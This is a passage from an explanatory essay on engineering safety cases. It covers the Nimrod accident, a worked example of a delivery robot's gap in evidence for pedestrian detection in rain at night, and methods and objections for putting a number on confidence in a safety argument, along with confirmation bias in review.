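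Reviewers therefore have to read the documents, and some reviewers need to know the machine. A pilot could have corrected the statement about the duct from memory. A check for missing links would not have found the gap for the overflow valve either, because nobody had identified the hazard of fuel running from the valve into the bay. Service records showed that on earlier flights fuel had escaped from this valve and re-entered the fuselage further back.

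Language models can help search for defeaters. In *CoDefeater* (2024), Usman Gohar and colleagues had models look for defeaters in the arguments for two systems, and the models found both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so the study probably understates what they can now do. But even a better model is limited by the documents it is given. With only the Nimrod safety case, a model could have flagged the bay's fire suppression system as something to check, but it would have taken the aircraft's drawings to show that the bay didn't have one. With the maintenance records, the model could have detected that the leak rate was wrong.

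Reviewing a long list of suggested doubts also takes work. If a model proposes 200 defeaters and 150 are irrelevant, an engineer still has to dismiss those 150 and may become careless before reaching the important ones.

### One gap worked through: rain at night

The delivery company's original top claim covers daylight only. Suppose the company wants to deliver in the evening too. It has tested pedestrian detection on dry nights and in daytime rain, but never in rain at night, when wet pavements reflect headlights, drops on the lens scatter light, and many people wear dark coats. The robot may miss pedestrians in these conditions, and this possibility is a defeater for claim 2.4, that the robot detects all pedestrians.

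The company has five options:

| Option | Change to the argument | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gather data | A test report on rainy nights goes under claim 2.4 | Whether the tests resemble real streets |
| Narrow the operating domain | The top claim excludes rain after dark | What the robot does when rain starts during a delivery |
| Add a safeguard | A new claim: if the robot misses somebody, the contact is harmless | Whether the safeguard works, and for whom |
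| Monitor in use | An indicator with a threshold goes on claim 2.4 | Whether the claim is true today |
| Accept the gap | The defeater stays in the argument, marked as accepted | Everything that was in doubt before |

Gathering data is the only option that answers the original question. To show with 95% confidence that the robot misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100, the company needs about 300 encounters without a miss. If staff can stage one every four minutes, that takes 20 hours, or five wet evenings of four hours each. Showing that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take 50 evenings. The company could use sprinklers instead of waiting for rain, but a reviewer could then object that sprinklers produce larger drops than drizzle. The encounters also need to vary, since 300 runs past the same dummy are closer to one test than to 300.

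Narrowing the operating domain is quick and cheap, but it replaces one gap in the evidence with another. A robot 1.5 kilometres from the depot needs 15 minutes to drive home at 6 km/h. If rain starts, the robot must either drive home in the rain, for which the company has no evidence, or stop and wait on a dark pavement, where somebody may trip over it. Claim 3, about leaving the operational design domain, now needs evidence that the robot can detect rain and that it is visible when parked.

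As a safeguard, the company could halve the speed to 3 km/h and fit a bumper that stops the robot on contact. On wet leaves, the stopping distance would fall from 1.21 metres to 0.43. A lower speed does little to prevent a collision if the robot has not detected the person, but it weakens the impact. For a robot of 60 kg (an assumed weight), the kinetic energy falls from 83 joules to 21. The company would still need evidence that an impact at this speed does not knock over a frail person or a small child.

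Through monitoring, the company learns whether it was right only after pedestrians have been exposed to the risk. As with the cameras on Austin's school buses, the observer has to be independent of the robot, so for the first few weeks an attendant could walk behind each robot, count the people it passes and stop it if necessary.

Accepting the gap can be reasonable if the exposure is small and somebody remains responsible for it. The entry in the company's log might read:

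- Gap: no data on detecting pedestrians in rain after dark.
- Reason for accepting it: one robot, at 3 km/h, within 300 metres of the depot, with an attendant who can stop it.
- Owner: the head of operations.
- Expiry: 30 November, the next change to the detection software, or the first contact with a person, whichever comes first.

The Nimrod's open hazards had recommendations for further work, but a recommendation does not oblige anyone to do the work by a certain date. If the robot's permission to go outdoors on wet nights has an expiry date, the permission ends unless someone acts by then.

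The company's best course is to exclude rain after dark at first, use the attended robot to gather data on wet evenings, and widen the top claim once the results support it. Just accepting the gap would be hard to defend, because the missing tests would take only about a week of wet evenings.

### Putting a number on confidence

Several researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. With such a number, an assessor could compare two safety cases or see which gap to close first.

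Diemert and Weber describe a method by Chris Hobbs and Martin Lloyd that uses a Bayesian network. The assessor gives each piece of evidence a probability and specifies how subclaims combine to support each parent claim. Suppose the parent claim is that the robot avoids pedestrians after dark, which requires both detection (belief 0.9) and braking (belief 0.95). The assessor also allows a 5% chance that the parent claim is false even if both subclaims are true. Confidence in the parent claim is then 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81.

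Confidence in a claim falls quickly as the number of sub-claims it needs grows. If it needs ten independent sub-claims and the assessor is 95% sure of each, the assessor can be only about 60% sure that all ten hold. A single probability also doesn't show whether evidence is missing or mixed. An assessor with no data on rainy nights might put the chance that a robot detects a pedestrian on a rainy night at 0.5, and so might one who has seen the robot detect 50 pedestrians and miss 50.

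In Dempster–Shafer theory, the assessor divides belief into a part for the claim, a part against it and a part that remains uncommitted. With 0.6 for, 0.1 against and 0.3 uncommitted, the probability of the claim lies between 0.6 and 0.9. In the version by Yassir Idmessaoud and colleagues, the assessor rates how acceptable the claim is and how sure they are of that judgement, each on a five-point scale.

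Subjective logic uses the same three parts and can calculate them from test counts. Herd and Heinemann give the formulas for r successes and s failures:

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

A traffic cone detector with 2,334 hits and 106 misses has a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. A detector with 22 hits and one miss has almost the same success rate, but its uncertainty is 0.08, about a hundred times higher. The robot has no recorded successes or failures on rainy nights, so its uncertainty there is 1.

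The formula's weakness is that it measures the amount of evidence but not its relevance. If the company entered 2,000 detections from dry nights, the uncertainty would almost disappear, although the gap would be as large as before. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the quality of their data, so the calculation still depends on an expert's judgement of how much to add.

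### The objection to the numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve proposals of this kind in a 2017 paper. Supporters had usually presented one example in which their method gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could give implausible answers. They concluded that such methods need much more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

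In an invented example, an aircraft's safety case covers ten hazards. The evidence for nine is excellent, with a confidence of 0.99 each, but there is none for the tenth, a fire. Averaging confidence across all ten hazards gives 0.89, and a manager who sees only that number would probably approve the aircraft.

Supporters have two main answers. Bloomfield and Rushby would not calculate anything until the argument was logically complete, with every defeater answered or accepted, so the missing fire evidence would prevent any calculation. Diemert and Weber's own method, Certus, lets the author choose how beliefs combine at each step. If the author sets confidence in the parent claim to the lowest confidence among its sub-claims, the missing fire evidence brings it to zero.

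Both answers deal with the fire, but neither removes the difficulty. Taking the lowest value hides accumulated doubt, since ten sub-claims at 0.95 would still give 0.95, whereas multiplying them gives about 0.60. The result therefore depends on the rule, and an author who wants approval can choose a favourable one. It is safer to use the numbers to find where more evidence would help most than to use them as a threshold for approval.

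Graydon and Holloway also complained that the supporters presented "no empirical evidence of scalability". Diemert and Weber respond with what they believe is the first study of the question. They model an argument with 226 claims and 132 items of evidence, about the size of the published cases, and count the decisions an assessor has to make. Their average-case count assumes software supplies sensible defaults for four out of five steps.

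| Method | Decisions, average case | Decisions, worst case | Hours, average case | Hours, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 390 | 10,141 | 13 | 270 |
| Bayesian network | 480 | 971 | 14 | 18 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 735 | 1,716 | 26 | 34 |

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that the hours rest on two guesses: five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision. On these figures, the effort looks modest for a safety case that took years to write. At five minutes each, the 132 items take 11 hours, which is most of the average total for Certus and for the Bayesian network. Dempster–Shafer looks twice as slow mainly because it needs two judgements per item, each assumed to take five minutes. If the assessor reads each document once and makes both judgements together, the Dempster–Shafer total falls to about 15 hours.

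Five minutes is also very little time to judge a hazard analysis. At one hour per document, any of the three methods would take more than 130 hours. Nearly all of that is reading, which a competent assessor has to do anyway, so the calculation may add little time. The study did not measure real assessors, and both researchers developed Certus. Diemert also works for a company that sells tools for managing safety cases.

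### Confirmation bias

These methods don't help much if the people using them are looking only for reassurance. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret information as supporting what one already believes. Writing a safety case encourages it, because the aim is to show that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave warns that Goal Structuring Notation can make the bias worse, since the diagram starts with the desired conclusion at the top.

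Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) report in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* that many car developers still write the safety argument last, after finishing the design and tests. They then tend to build the argument around the documents they already have, and nobody asks for the missing test. Loba and colleagues want developers to draft the argument during the concept phase and revise it as the design changes. Developers can then spot a missing test while there is still time and money to run it.

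Developers usually rely on outside reviewers to find gaps, but *Assurance 2.0* points out that reviewers typically take part only now and then, and mostly towards the end, when a serious objection could delay the launch. *Assurance 2.0* therefore recommends that developers also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the delivery robot, one engineer would spend a few days using the company's own data to try to prove that the robot will hit somebody on a wet evening. If the attempt succeeds, the company has found the gap before anyone is hurt. Even from a failed attempt, the company learns more than it would from another review of the original argument.

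A countercase works only if the engineer making it is free to show that the safety case is wrong. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes an MOD culture that rewarded people for conforming rather than for asking awkward questions, and argues that safety depends on people who keep asking "What if?" and "Can you show me?". An engineer who reports to the launch manager will find it difficult to ask such questions. Chen and colleagues still count confirmation bias among the problems that Assurance 2.0 does not handle well in practice.

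Too much doubt can also cause problems. Authors who fear criticism may add evidence just in case, and reviewers may reject good systems. Haddon-Cave complained of diagrams yards long, and an argument with a hundred defeaters could easily become one. *DesCert* (2022), a report on designing systems so that they are easier to certify, observes that the Nimrod safety case drew attention away from the simple requirement that fuel must not meet a source of ignition outside the engines. Authors can guard against this by sorting defeaters by potential harm and putting the worst few on the first page. For the Nimrod, that page would have had to include Hazard H73, which was still marked "Open".
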